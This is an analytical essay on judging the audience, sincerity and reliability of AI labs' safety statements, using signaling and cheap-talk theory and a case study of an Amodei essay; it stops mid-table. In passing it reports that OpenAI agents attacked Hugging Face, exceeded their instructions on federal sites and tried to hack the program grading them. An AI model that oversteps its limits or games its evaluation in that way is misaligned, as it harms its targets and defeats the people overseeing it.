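# Reading audience and intent in AI labs' public safety statements

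## Safety statements and the people they reach

A safety statement is any public claim or promise by an AI company about the risks of its systems or what it will do to limit them. Most of the important ones come from frontier labs, the companies that train some of the most capable AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have been the most outspoken in 2026. Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also train large models, and Nvidia sells the chips that much of the industry uses.

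In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, warned that the AI they were racing to build could endanger humanity. Both urged world leaders to work together on governing it, Compton and Lachter (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards*. They had new reasons for alarm. OpenAI had halted training in July after it became public that its AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had launched a cyberattack on the startup Hugging Face. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company halted training again in late September, hours after disclosing that other agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites.

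Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to list on the stock market, so in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), Garance Burke of the Associated Press asked what they stood to gain. Burke's answer was political advantage before the US midterm elections and money from the listings. The experts and former government evaluators Burke interviewed thought the companies wanted public favor and to help write their own safety rules. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, argued that talk of extinction distracts from existing harms, such as killing with the help of military AI. President Trump called the talk of risks to humanity a hoax that helps China.

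In reply, an Anthropic spokesperson told Burke that the company had asked for regulation for several years, and OpenAI's Liz Bourgeois pointed to the training pause. Neither reply really addresses the suspicion, because a company can ask for regulation for years and still profit from asking.

Anthropic has answered the charge that it makes no sense to build a dangerous technology while warning about it. In a passage that Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes, the company calls its position "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the front. The bet makes sense only if others will build the technology anyway and a careful lab at the front improves its rivals' conduct by more than it speeds them up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that the second condition is under strain,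 since "being ahead also accelerates the field." A company could make this argument because it believed it or because it wanted a respectable reason to keep building, and an observer cannot tell which by reading the argument more closely.

### The forms a statement takes

Labs make safety statements in six main forms.

- A joint pledge carries the signatures of several companies. On September 29, 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, as Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported.
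- A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic published its first, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023.
- A system card is the report on a model's abilities, tests and risks that a company publishes with a release. OpenAI issued one for its GPT-4 model in March 2023.
- An executive essay appears under the name of a company's leader, as when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called in September for slower progress.
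- A stock-market filing tells prospective shareholders what could go wrong. Anthropic's S-1, the document a company registers with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, dates from October 26, 2026 and gives 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors, by the count of Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*.
- An announcement of a delay reports that a company has put off training or releasing a model. Amodei made one on November 30, 2026, when he postponed the training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

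A single announcement usually mixes several kinds of claim, and it helps to separate them before deciding whether to believe it. When OpenAI announced its September pause, it reported an act (it had stopped training), made a promise (it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards") and offered a forecast (it expected to have to pause again). Someone with access to OpenAI's computers could check whether training had stopped. OpenAI would break its promise if it resumed before it had that confidence in its safeguards, but it would not break its word if the forecast turned out wrong.

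It is easy to blur the difference between a promise and a plan, and doing so often benefits the speaker. A lab that leaves the difference vague can get credit for a commitment now and later describe it as a plan that changed. AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks labs' commitments, advises companies to explain their plans for various situations but to distinguish those plans from binding commitments.

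### What each audience can give or withhold

An audience here means a group whose behavior the speaker wants to change. Many people who read a safety statement are not part of its audience, and one statement may have several audiences.

Employees and recruits can withhold labor that a frontier lab cannot easily replace. Anthropic's S-1 lists failure to keep key staff among the risks to shareholders. Staff can also draw public attention when they leave. In September the Anthropic engineer Jacob Coxon resigned in a post on X that called for a pause in development, and according to Burke, the companies used the post to advertise their own caution. Amodei describes how recruits can also influence other labs. When a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that, almost without fail, those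 companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so. He names no company or practice in that passage, and he has an interest in the story being true. His account is still plausible, because labs compete for the same few people.

Investors control very large amounts of capital. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public on November 19, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding in late September. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news of the postponed training run. A single day's price cannot show why investors bought, but it is evidence against the assumption that a company's share price falls whenever it slows down for safety.

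Governments can test, restrict or forbid a model. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government early access to their models. According to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), the signed version cut the voluntary review to 30 days from the 90 in an earlier draft, which Politico called a victory for the industry. Labs want permissions from governments as well as leniency. Amodei notes that some ways for companies to coordinate a slowdown are legally difficult and would need government support. Trump told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes," so a lab that asks Washington for binding rules may be speaking mostly to Congress, or to whoever governs next.

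If one lab slows down and its rivals carry on, the careful lab loses ground and dangerous systems arrive at about the same time. For such cases, AI Lab Watch recommends a conditional pledge, in which a lab promises to act once it has assurance that all other frontier labs will act too, and explains what would count as assurance. Gangwar (2026) reported in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that OpenAI representatives told reporters in September that they had talked with companies including Anthropic and Google about pausing development, and that Anthropic wants other companies to match its own delay.

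Safety statements reach customers, who bring in revenue, and the wider public, who vote. Bourgeois seemed to have both in mind when she told Burke that "people want to know AI is being developed safely." The researchers and campaigners who work on AI safety are a smaller audience with disproportionate influence. Anthropic once counted this community as its closest ally, and Nolan describes mounting criticism from it at the time of the November delay. These people have little money to withhold, but a lab that recruits on its reputation for responsibility probably needs their good opinion.

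When a company addresses one of these groups, the others usually hear it too. On September 29 Altman said that OpenAI would put off its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions." Staff could take this as a promise of freedom from shareholder pressure, and officials as a sign of restraint. Private investors, whom the company was asking for money that same week, could take it to mean their shares would stay hard to sell for a while. The White House accord, which several parties signed, was also open to different readings. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start," which leaves room for legislation, while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies "accepting responsibility," which suggests that legislation is unnecessary.

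### Audience, sincerity and reliability

People who argue about safety statements often mistakenly treat three questions as one: whom the speaker wants to influence, whether the speaker believes the statement, and whether the company will keep its promises.

In a September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a lab with access close to that of an employee. In the same sentence he called on governments to require other frontier companies to match the step, so he was speaking to governments and, through them, to rivals. Whether he believes that such evaluators reduce risk is a separate question, and the best evidence on it lies outside the essay. He was working on AI risks by 2016, years before Anthropic existed and had anything to sell. That history makes it hard to dismiss his general concern about safety as a sales pitch, though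 it shows less about his view of this particular measure. On reliability, Amodei reported in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, who are in a position to confirm or deny his account.

Anthropic's request that governments bind everyone could come from self-interest, since a rule for all would spare the company from bearing the burden alone, or from fear, since an accident at a rival's lab could hurt everybody. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's warnings have brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture, meaning an attempt to bend regulation to one's own advantage. Each accusation implies a different audience, with hype aimed at investors and customers, doomerism at a fearful public, and capture at governments. A critic who proved any of them would show whom the company hoped to influence and what it hoped to gain, but would still have to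 show that the company did not believe its own warning.

Some safety statements are openly strategic. Amodei calls his strategy a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, becomes known for it, and relies on competition for staff and customers to push other companies to copy it. The plan requires publicity because other companies can't copy a practice they haven't heard of. AI Lab Watch, which has no model to sell, likewise advises labs to announce their good actions, because an announcement makes the lab more likely to follow through, earns it credit, and encourages others to do the same. On this view, a lab that kept quiet about its precautions would do less good, so advertising them is only weak evidence of bad faith.

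Sincere promises can fail too. A chief executive speaks for an organization of thousands and does not control the competition it faces. Anthropic admits with unusual frankness in its S-1 that its models could develop so quickly that it would be unable to put adequate safety measures in place. A promise of adequate measures could then fail even if everyone who made it was sincere. Failures can also start inside the company. Basu recounts that on the day of the White House accord, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. In such a company, some people may sincerely support a public assurance while others decide not to act on it. A lab can also keep a commitment it made insincerely, for example by giving evaluators access only to please Congress.

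Some promises are hard to judge even for an observer who assumes they are completely sincere. Amodei wrote in November that he believes AI can be built safely, and added, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop." OpenAI similarly promised to resume training only when confident. Each promise depends on what the company believes, so the company alone decides when it applies. If Anthropic never stops, its leaders may have kept their belief, or they may have lost it and carried on, and an outside observer could not tell which.

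## When a statement carries information: cheap talk and costly signals

In November Amodei promised that Anthropic would stop if it lost its belief in safe AI. A lab that never meant to stop could make the same promise, since making it requires no sacrifice and nobody could prove it false. Economists have studied this kind of problem since the 1970s as signaling, in which one party knows something about itself that another has to infer from what it says and does. With safety statements, an observer has to infer whether a lab is committed, meaning it will make sacrifices for safety, or uncommitted and only wants people to think it will. The observer cannot see which sort of lab is speaking but can ask how likely each sort would be to make a particular statement.

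### How far a statement should move an observer

Suppose an observer puts the chance that a lab is committed to safety at 40%, and the lab then publishes a warning about the risks of AI. The observer estimates that 90% of committed labs would publish such a warning, and that 80% of uncommitted labs would too, because it makes them look responsible. Out of 100 labs like this one, 36 of the 40 committed labs would publish, and so would 48 of the 60 uncommitted labs. So 36 of the 84 labs that publish are committed, or about 43%, which means the warning raises the observer's estimate by about three percentage points.

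Now suppose the lab does something that 60% of committed labs would do but only 10% of uncommitted ones. Out of the 100 labs, 24 committed and 6 uncommitted ones would do it, so the chance that this lab is committed rises to 80%.

Both results come from Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. The observer multiplies the starting odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the evidence is from a committed lab as from an uncommitted one. This observer starts at 40%, or odds of 2 to 3. The warning has a likelihood ratio of 90/80, or 1.125, so it barely changes the odds. The act has a ratio of 6, so it raises the odds to 4 to 1. The table gives the results for this observer and for a skeptic who starts at 10%.

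| What the lab does | Likelihood ratio | Observer who starts at 40% | Skeptic who starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes the warning | 1.125 | 43% | 11% |
| Publishes no warning | 0.5 | 25% | 5% |
| Takes the act | 6 | 80% | 40% |
| Does not take the act | 0.44 | 23% | 5% |

In this example nearly every lab issues warnings, so an observer learns little from one more warning and much more from a lab that refuses to give one. The skeptic's column also shows that two reasonable people can see the same costly act and still disagree about the lab afterwards.

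Repeated warnings usually aren't independent evidence, because a lab that had reasons to publish the first would have the same reasons to publish the rest. Ten warnings with a ratio of 1.125 each would take the first observer from 40% to 68% only if they were independent. An essay, a speech and an interview on one theme in one month should count as roughly one statement.

These percentages are invented, and nobody could measure the real ones because there is no set of labs whose types are known. An observer has to estimate them, mostly by asking how hard it would be for an uncommitted lab to do the same thing.

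### Costs that differ between labs

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, answered that question for job seekers. In his example, some workers produce 1 unit of value and others produce 2, and an employer cannot tell them apart when hiring. Workers can acquire education, which doesn't change what they produce. Each unit costs a less productive worker 1 and a more productive worker 1/2, in money and effort combined. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** units of education and 1 to everyone else.

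A less productive worker ends up with 2 − *y\** with the education and 1 without it, so she won't get it if *y\** is above 1. A more productive worker ends up with 2 − *y\**/2 with the education, which is better than 1 as long as *y\** is below 2. If the employer sets *y\** between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers get the education, and the employer's beliefs about both groups are correct. Economists call this a separating equilibrium.

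The same reasoning applies to labs. Let *B* be what credibility is worth to a lab, in recruits, official goodwill or anything else it wants. A committed lab will take an act that earns credibility if the act costs it less than *B*. An uncommitted lab will decline if the act costs it more than *B*. The act therefore separates the two when

cost to a committed lab < *B* < cost to an uncommitted lab.

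Whether an act distinguishes committed labs from uncommitted ones depends on the difference in what it costs them, not on the size of the cost alone. Suppose credibility is worth $500 million to either kind of lab. If an act costs every lab $400 million, both kinds will do it, and if it costs every lab $5 billion, neither will, so an observer learns nothing in either case. If it costs a committed lab $20 million and an uncommitted one $900 million, only the committed lab will do it. The act then separates them perfectly, even though the committed lab spends little.

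The same safety measure can be harder for one lab to adopt than for another. Embedded evaluators are a plausible example. Their desks and computer access cost about the same anywhere, but an uncommitted lab that has been skipping its safety tests would have to start running them or risk exposure, whereas a committed lab has already run them. An observer who hears about a safety measure should therefore look beyond the budget and ask what a careless lab would have to change to adopt it.

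A difference in costs is necessary, but Spence shows that it is not enough. If workers can buy education only in blocks of one unit or three, one unit costs too little to deter the less productive workers, and three units cost the more productive workers more than they gain. Labs may face the same problem. A delay of a few weeks might be cheap enough for any lab to imitate, a halt of several years might ruin even a committed lab, and there may be little in between that a lab can credibly offer.

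The $900 million act no longer distinguishes the two types once credibility is worth $1 billion, because the uncommitted lab will then do it too. An observer should therefore be more suspicious of a given sacrifice when the lab has more to gain from looking safe, such as just before it sells shares or while a legislature is deciding whether to regulate it.

In Spence's model, it is also possible for everyone to buy the same education, in which case the employer learns nothing from it. Workers still buy it because anyone who skipped it would earn less. Safety frameworks could end up like this. If every frontier lab publishes one, an observer can't tell the labs apart by whether they have one, even if writing it takes a lot of staff time, though the contents might still help. Spence also remarks that if education is productive enough relative to its cost, everyone will invest heavily in it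 and it may stop working as a signal. Similarly, a safeguard that keeps a model from leaking customers' data earns back its cost, so even an uncommitted lab would install it, which makes it weak evidence of commitment.

CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, defines costly signals a little differently, as statements or actions for which the sender will suffer a loss if it backs down, and sorts the costs into four kinds. It also warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments. This makes a lab's signals harder for an outsider to judge, because the separating condition depends on how costly the lab considers an act. An official who assumes that a postponed release means lost revenue could be giving the lab credit for a delay it needed for engineering reasons.

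### What cheap talk can convey

Most safety statements are cheap talk, meaning that labs give up almost nothing by making them. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) shows that cheap talk conveys no information when every type of speaker wants the same response. If all workers want a higher wage and can make any claim freely, they will all say whatever earns it, and the employer will learn nothing. "We take safety very seriously" is uninformative for the same reason, since committed and uncommitted labs both want the audience to believe it. But cheap talk can inform when speakers in different situations want different responses, so the theory does not justify ignoring every such statement.

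Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much cheap talk can convey when the speaker's and listener's interests only partly overlap. In an AI version of their model, a lab knows how safe its new model is, on a scale from 0 to 1 with every value equally likely. A government decides how much freedom to allow the model and wants that amount to equal its safety level. The lab mostly agrees, since it doesn't want a dangerous model loose either, but it always wants slightly more freedom than the facts justify, by an amount *b* called the bias. If the safety level is *θ* and the government allows freedom *a*, the government loses (*θ* − *a*)² and the lab loses (*θ* + *b* − *a*)².

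The lab cannot credibly report the exact number. If the government believed the reports, a lab whose model was at 0.50 would report 0.50 + *b*. The government would anticipate this and subtract *b*, which would tempt the lab to add more. The lab can credibly send only coarse messages, each covering a range of safety levels. At the border between two ranges, the lab must be indifferent between the two messages, so each range is wider than the one below it by 4*b*.

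With a bias of 1/20, each range is 0.2 wider than the last, so at most three fit between 0 and 1. They run from 0 to about 0.13, from about 0.13 to about 0.47, and from about 0.47 to 1. With a bias of 1/10, only two fit, with the border at 0.3. At 1/4 or above, only one fits, as Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) note when reviewing the model in *Noisy talk*, so the lab's words carry no information.

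The ranges get wider toward the flattering end. When the bias is 1/20, the most favorable message covers more than half the scale, so a government that hears it knows only that the model is somewhere between mediocre and excellent. The least favorable message covers a range a quarter as wide. Readers of safety statements therefore have a reason to take admissions more literally than reassurances, at least when the lab wants leniency from its audience. A lab that wanted to frighten its audience, perhaps to win rules that would burden its rivals, would have the opposite bias, and its alarming statements would be vaguer than its reassuring ones.

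Vagueness is poor evidence of bad faith. *Modeling Strategic Communication* (Crawford, 2017) describes it as a by-product of the speaker's incentive to lie, which persists even though the listener isn't fooled. An honest lab may be vague because nobody would believe a precise figure from it.

Vague language is also useful to a company because nobody can catch the company breaking it. In the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023, the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams" and "commit generally to advancing AI safety research." To score the first of these, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) had to supply its own test, which was whether a company names such a team and empowers it. An uncommitted lab could sign the original wording without any risk. A promise to publish particular test results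 before each release would be riskier for that lab, because a missing result would be obvious. Precise wording alone adds nothing to a claim that no one can check, but when a check is possible, precision can make the claim costlier for an uncommitted lab than for a committed one, which helps readers tell them apart.

Crawford reviews an experiment by Wang and colleagues that tested this theory on real people. A sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and sent a receiver a message, also from 1 to 5. The receiver then chose an action that determined both players' payoffs. The experimenters set the sender's bias, the gap between the two players' interests, at 0, 1 or 2. With no bias, senders told the truth and receivers believed them, as the theory predicts. With a bias of 2, the theory predicts that messages will carry no information, but senders still revealed a good deal of the truth while exaggerating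 in their own favor. Receivers trusted them more than this partial honesty justified. Messages were still more informative when the players' interests were closer, which is the theory's central prediction.

This suggests that cheap talk from labs probably carries some information, and that most audiences probably discount it too little. The first conclusion is less certain, because a student in an experiment may be reluctant to lie for a few dollars, whereas lawyers and publicists review a company's statements with a great deal of money at stake.

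Wang and colleagues introduced their experiment with a case from the technology bubble around 2000. The brokerage Merrill Lynch rated stocks from 1 (buy) to 5 (sell), and its analyst Henry Blodget rated no internet stock 4 or 5 during the bubble. He kept a favorable rating on one company as its shares fell from over $22 to about $4, while writing scornfully about it to colleagues. An investor who knew that he never used the bottom two grades should have treated a 3 as his worst rating. A reader can interpret a lab's risk levels in the same way by checking whether the lab has ever assigned the highest one.

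### Reputation in repeated dealings

A promise that takes no money or effort to make can still be credible if breaking it would damage the company's reputation. Spence deliberately set this possibility aside because job seekers enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. In his account, signaling costs take the place of reputation. Frontier labs have more opportunity to build one because they release models every few months to much the same employees, officials and customers.

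Reputation is enough to make a lab keep a promise when the lab would lose more than it gains by breaking it. Suppose credibility is worth *V* a year to the lab, and each year the relationship has a probability *p* of continuing on the same terms. A lab that breaks a promise gains *G* once and loses all its future credibility, which is worth *V* × *p*/(1 − *p*). If *p* is 90%, the loss equals nine years of credibility, and the lab will resist most temptations. If *p* is 50%, the loss equals only one year.

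So reputation works badly when few repetitions are left, and it also fails when *G* is enormous. Both problems arise when a lab decides whether to hold back a system that could be hugely profitable and might be uncontrollable, which is the decision safety statements are ultimately about. A lab may face that choice only once, and if it expected the system to put it permanently ahead of its rivals, it would have little further need for anyone's trust. A record of publishing system cards on time is some evidence that next year's will be on time too, but much weaker evidence that the lab would hold back such a system.

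New management is the third weak point. A reputation belongs to the company, but the people who earned it can leave, and their successors may value it differently or plan to stay only a few years. New owners raise a similar doubt. Anthropic built its reputation for caution as a private company, and its new public shareholders might press it to change how it weighs *V* and *G*.

Reputation can even make a good record misleading. An uncommitted lab that cares about its standing will keep its small promises so that it can profit from breaking a large one later. Until then, it behaves just like a committed lab. Sobel notes that concern for reputation changes behavior, but that whether it makes signals more or less informative depends on the case. The best evidence from a lab's record is therefore what it did when it had a lot to lose by keeping its word. All of this assumes that people can tell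 when a lab breaks a promise, which they can't if the promise depends on the lab's private beliefs.

### Beneficence signaling

Signaling theory developed through the study of job seekers, advertisers and animals. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) applies it to AI developers. Beneficence signaling covers all the ways developers can convey that their technology, and how they build it, will be good for society. These include press releases, ethical principles, audits, omissions and any other conduct people can see, whether or not the company meant it as a message.

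Rosenstock argues that an explicit commitment to behave ethically cannot by itself signal ethical intent. To do so, it would have to reliably accompany ethical conduct, and usually nothing ensures that it does. The people who write a company's AI principles may describe their own intentions honestly, but the document may still be useless for predicting what the company will do, because the company's incentives favor different conduct.

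Rosenstock recommends looking for signals that are hard to fake. Some gazelles leap high when they see a predator, and a slow gazelle can't do this convincingly. Poisonous frogs warn predators with bright colors, but harmless frogs can copy those colors. Rosenstock treats a signal's cost and the difficulty of faking it as two views of the same thing. Observers of AI labs can often judge the difficulty of faking more easily. It is hard to estimate what an outside audit would cost an uncommitted lab in dollars, but fairly easy to ask whether such a lab could pass one.

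Rosenstock also stresses that signals become less informative once people reward them, because companies learn to produce them without the conduct that used to come with them. In the earlier example, 60% of committed labs and 10% of uncommitted labs performed the act, and seeing it raised an observer's estimate that a lab was committed from 40% to 80%. If customers and officials begin to reward the act and half of the uncommitted labs take it up, seeing it raises that estimate to only 44%. Amodei's "Race to the Top" would have this effect if it worked, since each practice that rivals copied would do more good but reveal less about which labs are committed.

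Rosenstock argues that deception lasts longest where terms are loosely defined. A shopkeeper who sells two kilograms of rice as five will soon lose customers, but one who sells rice by the "unit" can shrink the unit a little every year. The meaning of "responsible" or "adequate safeguards" can shrink in the same way.

The paper does not test its framework on what companies have done, so it cannot show which signals from AI labs have predicted good conduct. Its most useful advice may be to stop trying to detect intentions. Rosenstock argues that nobody can observe them, and that it is better to design demands so that a self-interested company meets them by behaving well.

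### Labs that are not two fixed types

Real labs are committed to different degrees, change over time, and consist of people who disagree with one another, so sorting them into committed and uncommitted, as the discussion so far has done, is a simplification. The theory accounts for some of these complications better than others.

Spence points out that his reasoning works with many groups, or a continuum, as well as with two, so it extends easily to degrees of commitment. Sobel states the general requirement, known as the single-crossing condition. If one lab is only just willing to take a costlier act in return for more credibility, any more committed lab must strictly prefer to take it. More committed labs will then take acts at least as costly as those of less committed labs, so an observer can rank labs without having to label them.

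Change is harder to handle, but an observer can allow for it by giving older evidence less weight. Take the observer who was 80% confident that a lab was committed after seeing a costly act. Suppose that a committed lab has a one-in-five chance each year of losing its commitment, and that uncommitted labs never become committed. With no further evidence, the observer's confidence should fall to 64% after one year and 51% after two. A lab that wants to stay trusted would have to keep sending signals, and a sacrifice it made several years ago should earn it only part of the original credit.

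Disagreement inside a company is a more serious problem for the idea that the company has a type. Rosenstock cautions that intention is a complicated notion for a collective, and that even an individual's intention shows only in how they behave in particular circumstances. The sensible response is to define commitment by conduct, as a willingness to give up a certain amount for a certain kind of safety, whatever the people inside feel. A company with a divided board can be committed in this sense if the cautious side reliably wins.

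But this definition limits what any signal can show. Spence observes that education may indicate ability for some jobs and not for others. Similarly, a lab may willingly pay to keep its models from helping terrorists but refuse to slow down for any reason. The amount also matters. A lab that gives up $100 million for safety has shown that it will give up that much, and perhaps somewhat more. Concluding that it would also give up $100 billion assumes that the lab has a fixed character, which is the weakest part of the two-type model.

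A lab can also get around the problem by making its type matter less. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use a decisive advantage in AI to overpower them. The United States could try to show that it would not want to, or it could change its options so that it would have no incentive or no ability to do so. A lab could take the second route by giving an outside body a veto over its releases. Observers would then need to know less about what the lab is like, but they would need to know whether it could revoke the veto.

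## Inferring the intended audience from venue, timing and content

In Spence's model, a job seeker has to convince one employer, and in the model of vague reports, a lab has to convince one government. Real labs rarely have just one audience. When a lab warns about its models, investors, officials, staff and rivals all read the same statement, and each additional reader changes what the lab can credibly say.

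### What a second listener does to a message

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) gives a simple model of this problem. A speaker knows which of two situations is real, and two listeners do not. Each listener then picks one of two actions, and everything the speaker tells them is cheap talk. In private, he will be honest with a listener if, in both situations, he does at least as well when she knows the truth as when she believes the opposite. In public, he makes the same comparison using his total payoff from both listeners.

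Suppose a lab knows whether its new model is dangerously capable or ordinary. If it says "our models are dangerous," investors take this to mean the models are capable and put in more money, while the government sees a need for rules. The table shows, in invented units, what the lab gains by telling the truth rather than lying.

| Listener | Lab with a dangerous model | Lab with an ordinary model |
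|---|---|---|
| Investors | +5 | −3 |
| Government whose rules the lab fears | −2 | +4 |
| Total in public | +3 | +1 |
| Government whose rules the lab wants | +2 | −2 |
| Total in public | +7 | −5 |

Either lab would like investors to think its model is dangerous, so investors can't learn anything from what it tells them privately. If the labs fear regulation, either would also like the government to think its model is ordinary, so officials can't learn anything from a private statement either. When a lab speaks publicly, these incentives pull in opposite directions, and both labs gain more overall from telling the truth than from lying. Each therefore tells the truth, although it would have lied to either audience alone. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. One of their examples is a firm that wants bond raters to think it is rich and its union to think it is poor.

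The bottom rows cover the case where the lab would welcome rules, perhaps because they would burden its rivals more. A lab with an ordinary model then gains from exaggerating to both audiences, so every lab will call its models dangerous and nobody will learn anything from the warning. The charge of regulatory capture is therefore partly a claim about information. If the charge is right, the audience that should have deterred the lab from exaggerating no longer does.

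Staff instead hear the warning as candor. Unlike the listeners in the model, they have worked with the systems and can recognize an exaggeration. If the lab with an ordinary AI model would lose 6 units to resignations and leaks by exaggerating, its net loss rises from −5 to +1 and the warning becomes informative again. Employees who own shares might be more forgiving.

An extra listener can also prevent a conversation that would have been honest in private. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion. In their example, heads of state might bargain frankly in private but would only posture if the public heard every word. Similarly, a lab might tell a government testing office that its safeguards are failing but be unable to admit it in front of shareholders. The lack of a public admission is therefore weak evidence about what officials know.

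In the two-situation model, a speaker who would be honest with each listener separately will also be honest with both together. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, found that this result fails with three types of speaker. Talk can then be informative in private even though no public statement is credible.

Sometimes the speaker does best by revealing nothing. Farrell and Gibbons imagine a boss who knows which of two employees will get a promotion. Each will stay if she thinks she has a fair chance, but the loser will leave if she learns the truth, so a boss who wants to keep both tells them nothing. A lab may have the same reason to be vague about whether it would give up growth for safety, because a clear yes would drive away some investors and a clear no would drive away some staff.

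Costly acts can also be hard to interpret when more than one audience is watching. *Simultaneous Signalling to the Capital and Product Markets* (Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein, 1988) studies a firm that chooses how to finance itself while observed by both investors and another party, such as a competitor. Earlier work had concentrated on separating equilibria, as in Spence's example. When a competitor is watching, the only reasonable outcomes are often those in which all firms make the same choice. A strong firm may not want to look strong if that would bring a competitor into its market. Two labs may therefore behave identically even though they are quite different.

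The general idea has some laboratory support. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov had people play games of this kind and found clear evidence that adding a second audience changes communication between the speaker and the first. Farrell and Gibbons's theory still leaves out a good deal. It sets reputation aside and assumes that neither listener cares what the other does, whereas investors in AI companies care very much what governments do.

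### A test and seven clues

To find out whether a group is part of a statement's audience, an observer can imagine a version written for everyone else and look for sentences in the original that would serve no purpose there.

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter on AI, used the content of Amodei's January 2026 essay to infer its intended audience. For readers like him, much of the essay only restated Amodei's known positions. He concluded that it was aimed at someone who knew the basics, hadn't thought much about them, and would listen because of who was speaking.

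The test also picks up people the speaker only fears, such as securities lawyers, who may change a text a lot even though the speaker doesn't hope to persuade them. Nobody can run the test directly, because that would require rerunning history with one audience removed. A leaked private document is the closest substitute. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (October 2026) discussed a leaked AI bill that Anthropic had drafted. He judged it stronger than an existing proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and thought it might be no better than passing nothing because it would have overridden so much state law. A reader can compare that draft with the company's public appeals for regulation to see what Anthropic asked for when it expected fewer readers.

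An observer usually has only the published text and the circumstances of its release. These offer seven clues to the intended audience, but each can mislead because it may have an innocent or accidental explanation.

| Clue | What it may reveal | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Venue | Who sees the statement first | Reporters spread it everywhere within hours |
| Date | Which decision the speaker hopes to affect | Some important decision is nearly always pending |
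| Advance briefings | Whom the speaker wants to reach through the press | Outlets that had a copy may not mention it |
| Requests | Who could do what the speaker wants | A request sure to be refused may be meant for onlookers |
| Precision | Which promises the speaker expects people to check | People are more precise about what they control |
| Omissions | Whom the speaker is afraid of upsetting | Law or lack of space may explain the gap |
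| Differences between versions | What the speaker adjusts for each audience | The speaker may have changed his mind |

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei's essay of September 12, 2026 is a good test of these cues, because many people have argued about whom he wrote it for. He says AI companies must slow the rate at which they make their models more capable, for two reasons. The first is that since about the summer, AI has been speeding up the building of the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second is that in the attack on Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them.

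Some of Amodei's sentences have an obvious audience. He promises that coordinated pacing would allow time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI." The mention of commercial advantage only makes sense if he is addressing companies and investors, and the mention of the American lead only if he is addressing Washington. His assurance that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress" would be odd in a letter to people who want a halt. The opening, on the diseases AI might cure and on his own early cancer, is for readers who might otherwise think he opposes the technology. Mowshowitz, who isn't one of those readers, writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that such openings are the most frustrating thing about Amodei's essays.

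It is harder to tell whether Amodei was addressing staff. He admits that similar but less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic. Employees would have known about these and might have found silence evasive. But the company had already published an account, so the admission carried little risk and he might have included it for any audience.

**Venue.** The essay appeared on Amodei's personal website. In *AI's 'Pacing' Obsession Misses Real Political Problem*, Weinberg writes that Amodei usually publishes his highest-stakes messages this way and is not naturally good on camera. If Amodei uses the same site for every audience, readers can infer little about the intended audience from that choice. The personal site can also mislead readers into thinking he speaks only for himself, when the text makes commitments on the company's behalf.

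*Anthropic wants to slow AI down* (Vonk, 2026) puts publication at 16:01 Dutch time on a Saturday. That is 10:01 a.m. in New York, which suggests a scheduled release. Saturday may have been chosen to give stock markets time to absorb the news, or the writing may simply have been finished on Friday.

Amodei gave a televised interview to accompany the September essay. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026), he calls the pace of AI a warning sign. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Axios received all 38 pages of the January essay before publication. Axios writes largely for people in politics and business, while CBS has a mass audience, so Amodei may have wanted to reach more ordinary voters in September. This is a guess based on two known briefings, and there may have been others.

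**Requests.** The essay proposes three steps, and only one of them binds Anthropic.

| Step | Who has to act | What Anthropic promised in September |
|---|---|---|
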